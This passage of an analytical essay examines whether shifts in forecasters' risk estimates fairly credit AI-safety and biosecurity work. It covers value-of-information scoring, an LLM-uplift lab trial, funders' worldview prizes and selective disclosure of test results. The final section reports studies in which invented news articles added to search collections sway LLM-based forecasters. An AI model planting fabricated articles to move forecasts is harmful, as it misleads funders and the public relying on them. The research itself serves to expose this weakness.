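Only the safeguard in the first row gets the credit it deserves. The testers who found the flaw lose two points of credit, even though they removed 18 points of risk. Those who missed it gain five points of credit without removing any risk.

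Unnoticed fixes are probably common. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security flaws, and much safety work consists of small corrections that nobody would think to announce. Forecasters can allow for this by assuming that companies quietly fix some number of flaws each year. Their forecast may then be about right, but it won't move when an engineer fixes a particular flaw, so the engineer gets no credit.

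False reassurance can also increase the actual risk. If the company responds to the clean result by ending a monitoring programme that had kept the risk three percentage points lower, the actual risk rises to 33% while the forecast stays at 5%.

### A test that finds a flaw

Before anyone runs the test, consistent forecasters can't expect its result to move their forecast in either direction. There is a 20% chance that the testers find the flaw and the forecast rises by 20 points, and an 80% chance that they find nothing and it falls by five. The average change is

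0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.

The test becomes valuable when someone can act on it. If the company can cut the risk from 30% to 12% once it knows about the flaw, the expected risk with the test is

0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 5% = 6.4%.

Without the test, the average risk would have been 10%, so the test lowers it by 3.6 percentage points. The entire reduction comes from the 20% of cases in which the testers find the flaw. In those cases the risk is 18 points lower than it would have been without the test, and 20% of 18 is 3.6. Yet the forecast in those cases ends at 12%, two points above where it began, so an evaluator who judges the test by how the forecast moved will conclude that it did harm.

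If testers ran a hundred such tests at different companies, they would find nothing in about eighty. Each of those eighty would get five points of credit, although the risk was 5% all along. The other twenty would each lose two points. The total would be 400 − 40 = 360 points, or 3.6 per test, which is exactly the average reduction in actual risk. A funder who paid for all hundred could trust that average. But the credit for every individual test would be wrong, and a funder who used it to choose next year's testers would drop the only twenty teams whose work had reduced the risk.

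Even the average is right only if forecasters didn't expect the tests. If they know that the company will test its system and fix what it finds, their forecast before the test is already 6.4%. It then falls by 1.4 points if the testers find nothing and rises by 5.6 if they find the flaw. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to zero, so a testing programme that everyone expects gets no credit, however many flaws it catches.

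A bad test can do better than a good one. If the testers overlook the flaw half the time, they find it in 10% of cases, and the test is worth only 1.8 points. Forecasters who know how often the testers miss the flaw will lower their forecast to about 7.8% after a clean result, and the average credit is then 1.8 points, as it should be. Forecasters who wrongly believe the test is perfect will go down to 5%. Clean results are now more common, so the average credit rises to

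0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.3 points,

compared with 3.6 for the test that catches every flaw. A test that never found anything would earn the full five points every time.

It is better to credit research of this kind for the decisions it improves. An evaluator would compare the expected risk when people decide knowing the result with the expected risk when they decide without it. If the testers find the flaw and nobody fixes it or takes any other precaution, the research has not reduced the risk, even though the forecast has risen to 30%. If the company could have cheaply applied the same fix without knowing whether the flaw was there, it could have reached 6.4% without the test, so the test again adds nothing. A clean result may also save the company from an expensive delay that would have made nobody safer, but that benefit is financial and does not reduce the risk.

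This method requires estimating what the company would have done without the research. The estimate is uncertain, but an evaluator can at least ask the people who made the decision and check whether they changed anything after seeing the result.

### The value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a measure that scores a result by how informative it is, whichever way it moves the forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions about the next few decades whose answers would tell people most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asked each what events would change their mind, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with branches for whether each one happens and a new probability of extinction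 at the end of each branch.

To compare questions, they calculate the value of information, or VOI. Write U for extinction, c for the event in the question, p for the current probability of U, p₁ for its probability if c happens and p₀ for its probability if c doesn't. Then

VOI = P(c) × D(p₁, p) + (1 − P(c)) × D(p₀, p).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a yes-or-no question it is

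D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The size of an update is zero if the probability stays the same and positive if it moves up or down. VOI weights the size of each possible update by its probability, so a shocking event that will almost certainly never happen has a low VOI. VOI is also how much forecasters expect their score on U to improve once they know the answer about c, under a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome.

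Someone who is nearly certain about U can't expect to learn much. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, a person who puts extinction at one in a million must think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises it to 0.1%. They therefore divide VOI by its highest possible value, the VOI of a question that would settle U completely:

maximum VOI = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

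For the invented test, p is 10%, p₁ is 30%, p₀ is 5% and P(c) is 20%. The two divergences are 0.154 and 0.017, which gives a VOI of 0.044. The maximum VOI is 0.325, so the test removes about 14% of the uncertainty.

Real questions score far below the maximum. Eight superforecasters rated some of the interview questions against the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. The best interview question, on whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response will be ineffective, reached 6.3% of the maximum. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, reached 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in forty.

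With only eight people, a single strong opinion can dominate an average. The same eight had helped pick the most promising interview questions in a quicker earlier round, which probably favoured those questions in the comparison. Nobody can yet check whether the superforecasters would change their minds by as much as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up when the first questions resolve in 2030.

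Judging the testers in the earlier example by VOI would be fairer than judging them by forecast shift, because they would get credit for finding the flaw. But VOI measures only knowledge, not what people do with it. The invented test has a VOI of 14% of the maximum whether or not the company can fix the flaw, but it changes the risk by 3.6 points if the company can fix it and not at all if it can't. Funders also can't assume that preventing something with a high VOI would lower the risk, because the links in the trees need not be causal, and the researchers did not ask whether they were. Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, was one of the more informative indicators for 2030, but a tax that lowered this revenue would not necessarily lower the risk.

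### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the laboratory trial that led forecasters to lower their probability of an outbreak. The trial tested whether LLMs help beginners with the skills needed to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on laboratory tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without LLMs and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

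The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Five of the 76 people without LLMs did (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with them (5.2%). The LLM group did better on four of the trial's five tasks, and a statistical model that pooled all five estimated that LLM access typically multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result, and puts the effect on completing all three core tasks between 0.69 and 2.4 times.

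Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives the median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
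| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, who know the work best. The groups were small, but the order stayed the same in more than three quarters of the institute's simulated resamples. Of the 15 people with the best forecasts across all the questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

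The forecasters expected roughly 21 successes in the LLM group, and there were four. It is less clear whether they were wrong about how much LLMs help. They expected LLMs to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a factor of 2.25, which lies just inside Active Site's range. The trial is good evidence that the tasks were harder than most people thought, but weaker evidence that LLMs gave beginners no help.

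That may be one reason the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, and eight of them did not change their forecasts. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so those may have caused some of the change, rather than the trial.

A funder who judges interventions by forecast shifts would credit Active Site's trial with reducing yearly risk by ten basis points. But the trial can make the world safer only through what people do with the result, for example if a biosecurity funder moves money from a problem that looks less urgent to one that looks more urgent. It could also do harm if an AI company decided, because of the result, that its models need less protection.

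The institute also asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found a fivefold benefit, with 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the other group succeeding. The median outbreak forecast rose to 0.7%, about twice its previous level. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and the question also covered accidental releases, which may have little to do with beginners. Judged by forecast shifts, the repeat trial would count as harmful because it raised the forecast by 0.4 percentage points, even though it would give companies and governments a much stronger reason to act than the original trial did.

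Later work suggests that the first trial may have reassured people too much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. In one of the core tasks, participants had to make several choices on paper before starting the practical work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the LLM group with choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, so poor manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Up to 41% of those 29 succeeded, about twice the rate that the original figures imply. Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models, of a kind that 2026 models no longer give.

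The forecasters did allow for some progress, expecting 7% of the LLM group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If better advice removes much of the obstacle, those figures are too low, and the revised outbreak forecast may be too. Only another trial can show how much difference the newer models make, and it may need different participants. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that help for experts matters more for existential risk than help for beginners, and will arrive sooner. If that is right, a panel could lower its forecast after every reassuring trial with beginners while the danger from experts grew.

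### Whether catastrophe forecasts follow the truth

The outbreak forecasts will at least resolve in 2028, although one year without an outbreak would be weak evidence about a risk of 0.2% or 0.3%. Nobody has a record showing that forecasts of extinction, or of the loss of a tenth of humanity, fell when the risk fell. The best available substitute is to check how well the same people forecast questions whose outcomes can be known.

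The 2022 tournament on existential risks had 172 questions, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025. They covered subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

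Doing better than the public is a modest achievement here, because individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage, since many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all forecasts may have done slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use forecast shifts, because a shift is a claim about how much something will change the future.

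The experts were clearly better than the superforecasters at predicting AI progress. Across three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters were more accurate, and forecasters typically overestimated how well beginners would do with AI's help, although they had underestimated how well AI would do on tests. An evaluator therefore can't correct a panel's forecasts about AI simply by shifting them all toward greater AI impact.

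These results don't show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of any long-term risk. Short-run accuracy may still matter, though. Thirty-eight questions measure one person's skill only roughly, so the correlation would be weak even if the best forecasters did judge long-term risks better.

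More questions resolve in 2030, and superforecasters and experts disagree on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters put at 1% and experts at 9%. The answer will be better evidence of who understands the speed of AI progress than of who understands the danger, because people can agree that AGI has arrived and still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

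AI forecasters have the same gap in their record. Alexander writes that researchers still need to find out how much worse these forecasters do on other kinds of questions than on traditional ones. Forecasting how much a safety project lowers the chance of extinction by 2100 is very different from answering a traditional question.

### Ranking interventions with a biased panel

A defender of forecast shifts can accept all this and reply that a funder only needs to rank projects. If a panel estimates every risk at a fifth of its true size, a project that removes one percentage point of risk appears to remove 0.2 points, and one that removes half a point appears to remove 0.1. The better project still ranks first and still looks twice as effective. A bias that adds or subtracts a constant doesn't change the measured effect at all. If the true risk is 8% without a project and 7% with it, a panel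 that estimates 3% and 2% still gets the one-point reduction right.

The nuclear survey gives this defence some support, because experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the level of risk but ranked the same general policy first.

A funder deciding whether to spend the money at all needs more than a ranking. If the first project costs $10 million, its true cost is $100,000 per basis point of risk reduction, but the panel's forecasts imply a cost of $500,000 per basis point. A funder who will pay at most $200,000 per basis point would wrongly reject the project.

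The ranking itself fails when the panel's bias differs between dangers. In the 2022 tournament, participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both errors could make a panel underestimate the danger, but there is no reason to expect the same factor for each. If the panel puts AI risk at a fifth of its true size and climate risk at half, an AI project that removes one point of risk appears to remove 0.2, while a climate project that removes 0.6 appears to remove 0.3. The funder would choose the climate project even though the AI project removes more risk.

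Comparing only AI projects doesn't solve the problem, because a panel can be wrong about the conditions the projects will face. For example, say one project prepares emergency controls that help only if AI progress is rapid, while another trains new researchers, who need years to become useful and so help only if progress is slow. The panel gives rapid progress a 10% chance when the true chance is 50%.

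| Project | Reduction if progress is rapid | Reduction if progress is slow | Panel's estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency controls | 2 points | 0 | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| Training researchers | 0 | 0.5 points | 0.45 points | 0.25 points |

The panel ranks the training programme first, although the emergency controls are four times as valuable. This kind of error could happen in practice, since Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had. The evaluator can reduce it by asking the panel to estimate each project's effect separately under rapid and slow AI progress, then weighting the estimates by the same probabilities of rapid and slow progress for every project. Those probabilities can come from whoever has the best record of forecasting AI progress.

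The conditional trees study also hints at how much rankings can differ between panels. Its superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% on average, while its experts, recruited mostly from people worried about AI, put it at 16.8%. Both groups rated the same question about 2030 as the most informative, namely whether AI systems will shut a substantial part of a country's population out of things like voting, bank accounts or the internet. They largely disagreed on the order of the other questions. Across the seven questions for 2030 that both groups rated, the correlation between their rankings is only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

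For one of those questions, the groups even disagreed about the direction of the change. On average, superforecasters said their probability of extinction from AI would nearly double if pathogens capable of causing extinction became feasible, while the experts said theirs would fall by about a fifth. Only four to six experts answered each question, so this difference may be due to chance. The rankings also compare questions rather than projects, and how informative a question is to someone depends on what they already believe. Still, the differences between the groups are a reason to ask more than one panel before relying on the order.

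Rankings also favour projects that outsiders can see. A well-publicised safeguard that cuts risk by 0.2 points will rank above a secret repair that cuts it by a full point, even if the panel has no bias about AI. An evaluator could tell the panel about the repair in confidence and ask for estimates with and without it. But unless the forecasters could inspect the system themselves, they would have to rely on the company's account of how dangerous the flaw was and how well the repair works.

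## Persuasion and publicity as ways to move a forecast

A company that describes its own repairs to a panel of forecasters wants to impress them, and so does anyone whose funding depends on a forecast. They can do so by making AI safer, giving the forecasters good evidence, or misleading them. In 2022 one funder openly offered money for persuasion.

### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, then at the Future Fund, announced its AI Worldview Prize. The fund would pay anyone who published an analysis that moved the fund's probabilities for three propositions far enough.

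| Proposition | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses much of its potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

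The starting probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he described them as fair betting odds. Smaller prizes included $200,000 for a new standard reference on one of the questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of the fund's position. Entrants had until 23 December.

The fund wanted information from the prize. Beckstead thought it quite possible that the fund's concern about AI was misguided, that it should focus on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. Any of these would change how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. He did not claim that the prize measured risk reduction, though an essay that lowered the 15% estimate to 5% might have freed money for other dangers.

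The fund judged the entries itself because its own beliefs determined its spending. Beckstead accepted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. As a check, the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. would choose a panel of superforecasters to review some popular or nominated entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the large prizes, the fund would pay at least $200,000, to at most one entrant for each proposition. An entrant who convinced the superforecasters but not the fund could therefore get much less than one who convinced the fund.

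Nobody learned how well this would have worked. In November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note saying the fund was now very unlikely to pay the prizes.

### What the prize encouraged people to do

In a footnote, Beckstead conceded that the prize might encourage people to have views different from his. He thought this was hard to avoid, since only information that changed the fund's beliefs could change its decisions. People who agreed with him could still compete for the $200,000 reference prize. A reader replied that confirmation can change decisions too, because a funder who becomes more confident in its 15% estimate might spend its money sooner rather than wait to learn more. Beckstead found this reasonable but thought that rewarding confirmation would make the contest harder to explain.

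Other readers worried about the thresholds. One pointed out that someone with evidence on both sides would have a reason to publish only one side, because the two might cancel out and leave the probability at 15%. Two essays might also reach a threshold together when neither could alone, and the prize might then go to whichever the judges read last. This reader suggested paying in proportion to how far each essay moved the probability.

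Another reader defended large thresholds with an example about spending. Suppose a funder thinks two scenarios are equally likely and splits its money evenly between them. If it learns that one scenario has a 51% chance, it moves 1% of its money to a use that is about 1% better. If it learns that the chance is 60%, it moves 10% of its money to a use that is about 10% better. The second update is ten times as large but worth about a hundred times as much. Paying in proportion to the shift would therefore overpay for small updates, at least when the funder cares only about its next decision.

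The money could also affect what entrants believed. One reader expected to be tempted by motivated reasoning and planned to settle on a probability before looking at the fund's. Another found that entrants could exploit the wording by counting any future nuclear war as a catastrophe caused by AI, since AI will probably play some part in the events leading to it. That might raise the probability without the fund learning anything new about AI.

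A reader who worked in AI governance also criticized the prize for rewarding estimates of the danger, when solutions would be needed whether the probability of catastrophe was 7% or 35%. Another reader observed that a working, affordable solution to the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) would greatly lower the judges' probability of catastrophe. Publishing one might have won the $1.5 million. But three months is very little time to solve alignment, so the prize would mostly attract people to writing persuasive essays, which they could finish in that time.

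The second reader expanded on this objection in a separate post. Researchers who choose their own projects usually work on what they think matters most, and a large prize for one narrow task can draw them away from it. Someone could forecast everything about AGI perfectly without making it any safer. The reply was that the information could be extremely valuable to a funder as large as the Future Fund. If an entrant had proved that the danger was much greater than 15%, the fund might have spent almost everything on AI, which could have paid for far more alignment research than the contest displaced. The second reader largely accepted this, and agreed that the details of a particular case usually matter more than such general arguments.

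This reply depends on the funder having a lot of money and being willing to change its plans. A panel with no budget can change its forecast by 20 points without changing how any money is spent, unless someone else acts on the forecast.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy started a similar contest, but without thresholds. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft) reports 135 submissions, six of which shared $225,000. One of the two $50,000 prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another winner argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default.

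In some cases the judges rewarded an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they disagreed with. Schukraft, the organiser, could easily imagine other judges picking different winners. When readers asked how far the essays had changed the judges' views, he replied that collectively the essays had not changed them much. He also said it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than Open Philanthropy, since the contest had asked for challenges to its views.

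Some readers took the list of contest winners as a sign that Open Philanthropy now thought AI less dangerous, and one was upset that this seemed to be happening just as the problem became urgent. A forecaster who lowered their estimate because these essays won would have made the same mistake, because the contest was likely to produce sceptical winners whatever the actual risk.

The essays may have had value beyond the shift they caused, though judged by that shift alone, the $225,000 bought almost nothing. A funder who invites the best objections to its views and still holds them afterwards has better grounds for its next grant, as the reader who wrote to Beckstead about confirmation had argued.

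### A tournament in which neither side gave way

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for its write-up of the 2022 tournament on existential risks, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views. The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 32 AI specialists. It ran from June to October in four stages, in which participants revised their forecasts and written reasons with their teams. Superforecasters and experts argued with each other only in the later stages.

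The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve soon and used reciprocal scoring for the distant ones. They also gave prizes for good written reasons, to encourage people to share their best arguments. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

Karger and colleagues find this lack of agreement less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views than if they were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. Participants may have looked for such evidence more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support of this explanation, the researchers report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These people also overestimated how worried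 everyone else was.

Participants also had simpler explanations. One superforecaster thought that most of the useful discussion was over within a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The organisers had spread people's attention across 59 questions, which left little time for the most important disagreements. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. The same superforecaster remembered one clear success, in which someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality was pointed to existing work on the subject and came to think the problem might be solvable.

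Forecasters who are hard to persuade could be useful to a funder. If four months of argument from well-informed people barely moved the panel, a grantee's press release probably won't move it much either. But the experts also failed to persuade the superforecasters about AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found that the experts' forecasts of that progress were more accurate. This suggests the superforecasters rejected some good evidence, at least about what AI would be able to do.

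A panel's reluctance to change its forecast protects a funder from misleading campaigns only if the panel resists bad arguments more than good ones. Suppose a panel moves a tenth as far as a more trusting panel would on any argument, good or bad. A sound project that rightly lowers the trusting panel's forecast by 10 basis points lowers the reluctant panel's by 1. A misleading campaign that lowers the trusting panel's forecast by 50 basis points lowers the reluctant panel's by 5. Under either panel, the campaign gets five times as much credit as the project.

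The superforecasters might have responded more to events than to arguments. They said they would more than quadruple their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 if AGI or something with a similar impact arrived by 2070. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how powerful AI will become, which events will eventually settle.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 forecasters and experts, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. An advocate who could choose which of these people sat on a panel could move its forecast much further than the participants in the 2022 tournament moved one another.

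### Publishing only the reassuring tests

Someone can influence a careful panel by choosing what to investigate, even when every published fact is true. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely, and both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

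Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. It then incriminates

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants.

Half of those 60% are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The judge knows what the prosecutor is doing and still convicts twice as often as a perfect investigation would lead them to.

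The judge's average belief is still 30%, since it is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the rest. A prosecutor paid in proportion to the judge's belief would therefore gain nothing. The prosecutor gains here because the verdict depends on a threshold, so the judge's belief can fall from 30% to zero without changing the verdict.

The Future Fund also used thresholds, and it paid for large movements in both directions. If it had paid only for lowering its probability of catastrophe from 15% to 7%, a sponsor would have preferred a worse inquiry. An inquiry that always revealed whether AGI would lead to catastrophe would have won 85% of the time, while one that missed a real danger 43% of the time would have won 91% of the time. Because the fund also paid for increases, an inquiry strong enough to leave the fund's probability either just below 3% or just above 75% would win $1.5 million whatever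 it found. This gives people a reason to look for decisive evidence, though it does not stop them from hiding part of what they find.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that nobody can hide a result. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the sender commits to one public experiment, may run others in private, and publishes only some of the private results. The receiver does not know how many private experiments the sender can run.

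The earlier example of an AI system with a possible flaw shows how much this can matter. The panel again starts with a forecast of 10%, based on a 20% chance of a flaw that raises the risk from 5% to 30%. Each test misses the flaw half the time, independently of the others, and never raises a false alarm. Suppose the system does have the flaw. A sponsor runs ten tests, five of which find the flaw, and publishes only the five that don't. The panel's new forecast depends on what it believes about the unpublished results.

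| What the panel believes | Probability of the flaw | Forecast risk |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor ran five tests and published them all | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| The sponsor was equally likely to run five or ten, and publishes only clean results | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| The sponsor ran ten tests and hid five | 100% | 30% |

Dai and colleagues use the term "naive belief" for the belief of someone who assumes that nothing is hidden. A naive panel here gives the sponsor 4.8 points of credit for a system that failed half its tests. A suspicious panel does better, but it also penalises honest sponsors. If a sponsor ran only five tests and all were clean, the suspicious panel still forecasts 6.6% instead of 5.2%, so the sponsor loses 1.4 points of credit it deserved.

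According to Dai and colleagues, concealment stops being a problem when the evaluator knows how many experiments the sponsor can run. If everyone knows the limit is ten, an honest sponsor can run and publish all ten, and any missing result exposes a dishonest one. An evaluator could try to create this situation by making sponsors register each test before running it. Medicine has tried something similar, but Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 clinical trials with mandatory reporting in which sponsors reported results within the one-year limit for only about 41%.

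How a funder pays also affects a sponsor's temptation to hide results. In the model, a sender has no reason to hide anything once the receiver is taking the action the sender likes best. If a funder pays a fixed sum whenever the forecast is below 7%, a sponsor whose registered test has brought it to 6% gains nothing from more clean results, but if the funder pays for every basis point, another clean result always earns the sponsor more. Paying per basis point removes the prosecutor's advantage in designing a weak test, but it gives a sponsor facing a trusting panel a constant reason to publish selectively.

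### Campaigns that warn the public

People who campaign about AI risk often want the public to raise its estimate of that risk. If they succeed, forecasts may rise even as the campaign makes the world safer.

Suppose AI poses an 8% risk of catastrophe if governments do nothing, and a law would cut that risk by two percentage points. The law has a 20% chance of passing, so the actual risk is 7.6%. A forecasting panel thinks the risk without the law is only 6%, so it forecasts 5.6%. The table shows three campaigns, two accurate warnings and one false reassurance. Both warnings convince the panel that the risk without the law is 8%, but only one also persuades politicians, raising the law's chance of passing to 50%. The false reassurance convinces the panel that the risk without the law is 4%, and leads politicians to drop the law.

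| Campaign | Actual risk | Forecast | Credit if only falls count in its favour | Credit if any movement counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that wins support for the law | 7.6% to 7.0% | 5.6% to 7.0% | −1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Warning that changes no policy | 7.6% to 7.6% | 5.6% to 7.6% | −2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False reassurance that kills the law | 7.6% to 8.0% | 5.6% to 4.0% | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

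If an evaluator rewards falls in the forecast risk, only the campaign that makes the world more dangerous gets credit. If the evaluator rewards movement in either direction, a campaign that frightens the panel and changes nothing else gets the most credit, and the useful warning gets the least, because the law it helps to pass brings the forecast back down.

A with-and-without estimate can solve this problem. After the panel has learned from the useful campaign, the evaluator asks it what the risk would be if that campaign had never happened. The panel answers 7.6%, compared with 7.0% now, so the campaign gets credit for lowering the risk by 0.6 percentage points. The panel still has to judge how much the campaign changed the law's chances, which is usually the hardest part.

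The Future Fund's prize could have had a similar effect on its own question. One reader noticed that a high answer would lead the fund to spend more on safety, which should then lower the answer. The reader suggested asking how high the risk would be if alignment and governance efforts stayed at their current level.

The organisers of a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* measured its effect by the change in participants' risk estimates. The event consisted of a short talk by the book's co-author Nate Soares, a longer conversation in which the host also raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Kestin and Soares report that the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Participants who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by three. None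 of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The newcomers and the people who already knew the arguments well had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up. An advocate paid for each point of change in an estimate would earn about four times as much per person from the newcomers. The newcomers may have had more to learn, or they may have been less able to spot a weak argument, and the survey doesn't show which.

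The survey's wording also excluded the most likely way for the event to reduce risk, because it asked participants to assume that AI companies would continue "largely unimpeded by external intervention". If the talk had persuaded someone to campaign for a law that later prevented a catastrophe, the correct answer to this question would not have changed. On another question, which is closer to what campaigners want to influence, the share of participants who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

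Both figures come from a small and unusual audience. About 180 people chose to attend, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for only half of them. Even before the event, their median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey that asked nearly the same question. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel pressure to give a higher answer, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. The second survey came right after the event, so it is unknown how many people still held their new view a month later. Publicity can shift someone's impression for a while, as Horn suspected when he noticed that his optimism had followed the news coverage.

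### Text that moves AI forecasters

An AI forecaster that searches the web reads press releases, campaign pages and news reports. Two studies from 2026 suggest that such a forecaster can be much easier to sway than the people in the 2022 tournament.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested forecasters built on small, openly available language models, using 500 questions whose answers were already known. They added invented news articles to the collection that the forecasters searched. A single invented article moved 56% of the forecasts that opposed it across the 50% line. Five invented articles moved the average probability by 13 to 22 points more than five balanced articles on the same subject. The cryptocurrency company Tether did not become insolvent in 2025, but five invented reports raised one forecast of its insolvency from 15% to 95%.

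The probabilities moved by about 21 points whether the articles were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. If more capable models behave the same way, a grantee's own blog could influence a forecast as much as a report by an independent newspaper. Lu and Zhang also saw forecasters make large errors because of genuine but misleading news, and suspect that the models treat anything on the right subject as strong evidence.

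More capable models were also easy to mislead. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested five models from leading companies. Adding one invented article to the material a model read reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had disagreed with the article. A genuine article in the same position changed the forecast about a third as often. Honest publicity can therefore move these models' forecasts too, though less.

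Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions and let them search a fixed archive of news. Because these systems search thoroughly, they found the invented article in about 90% of runs. The two systems reversed 63% and 74% of their forecasts that had opposed the article on political questions, but only 22% and 26% on sports questions.

An evaluator who checks only a panel's average accuracy could miss that invented articles are swaying its forecasts. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, average accuracy barely changed because the articles sometimes pointed towards the right answer. In Lu and Zhang's main test, the articles always argued against the original forecast, and the Brier score of their best forecaster worsened from 0.18 to 0.37.

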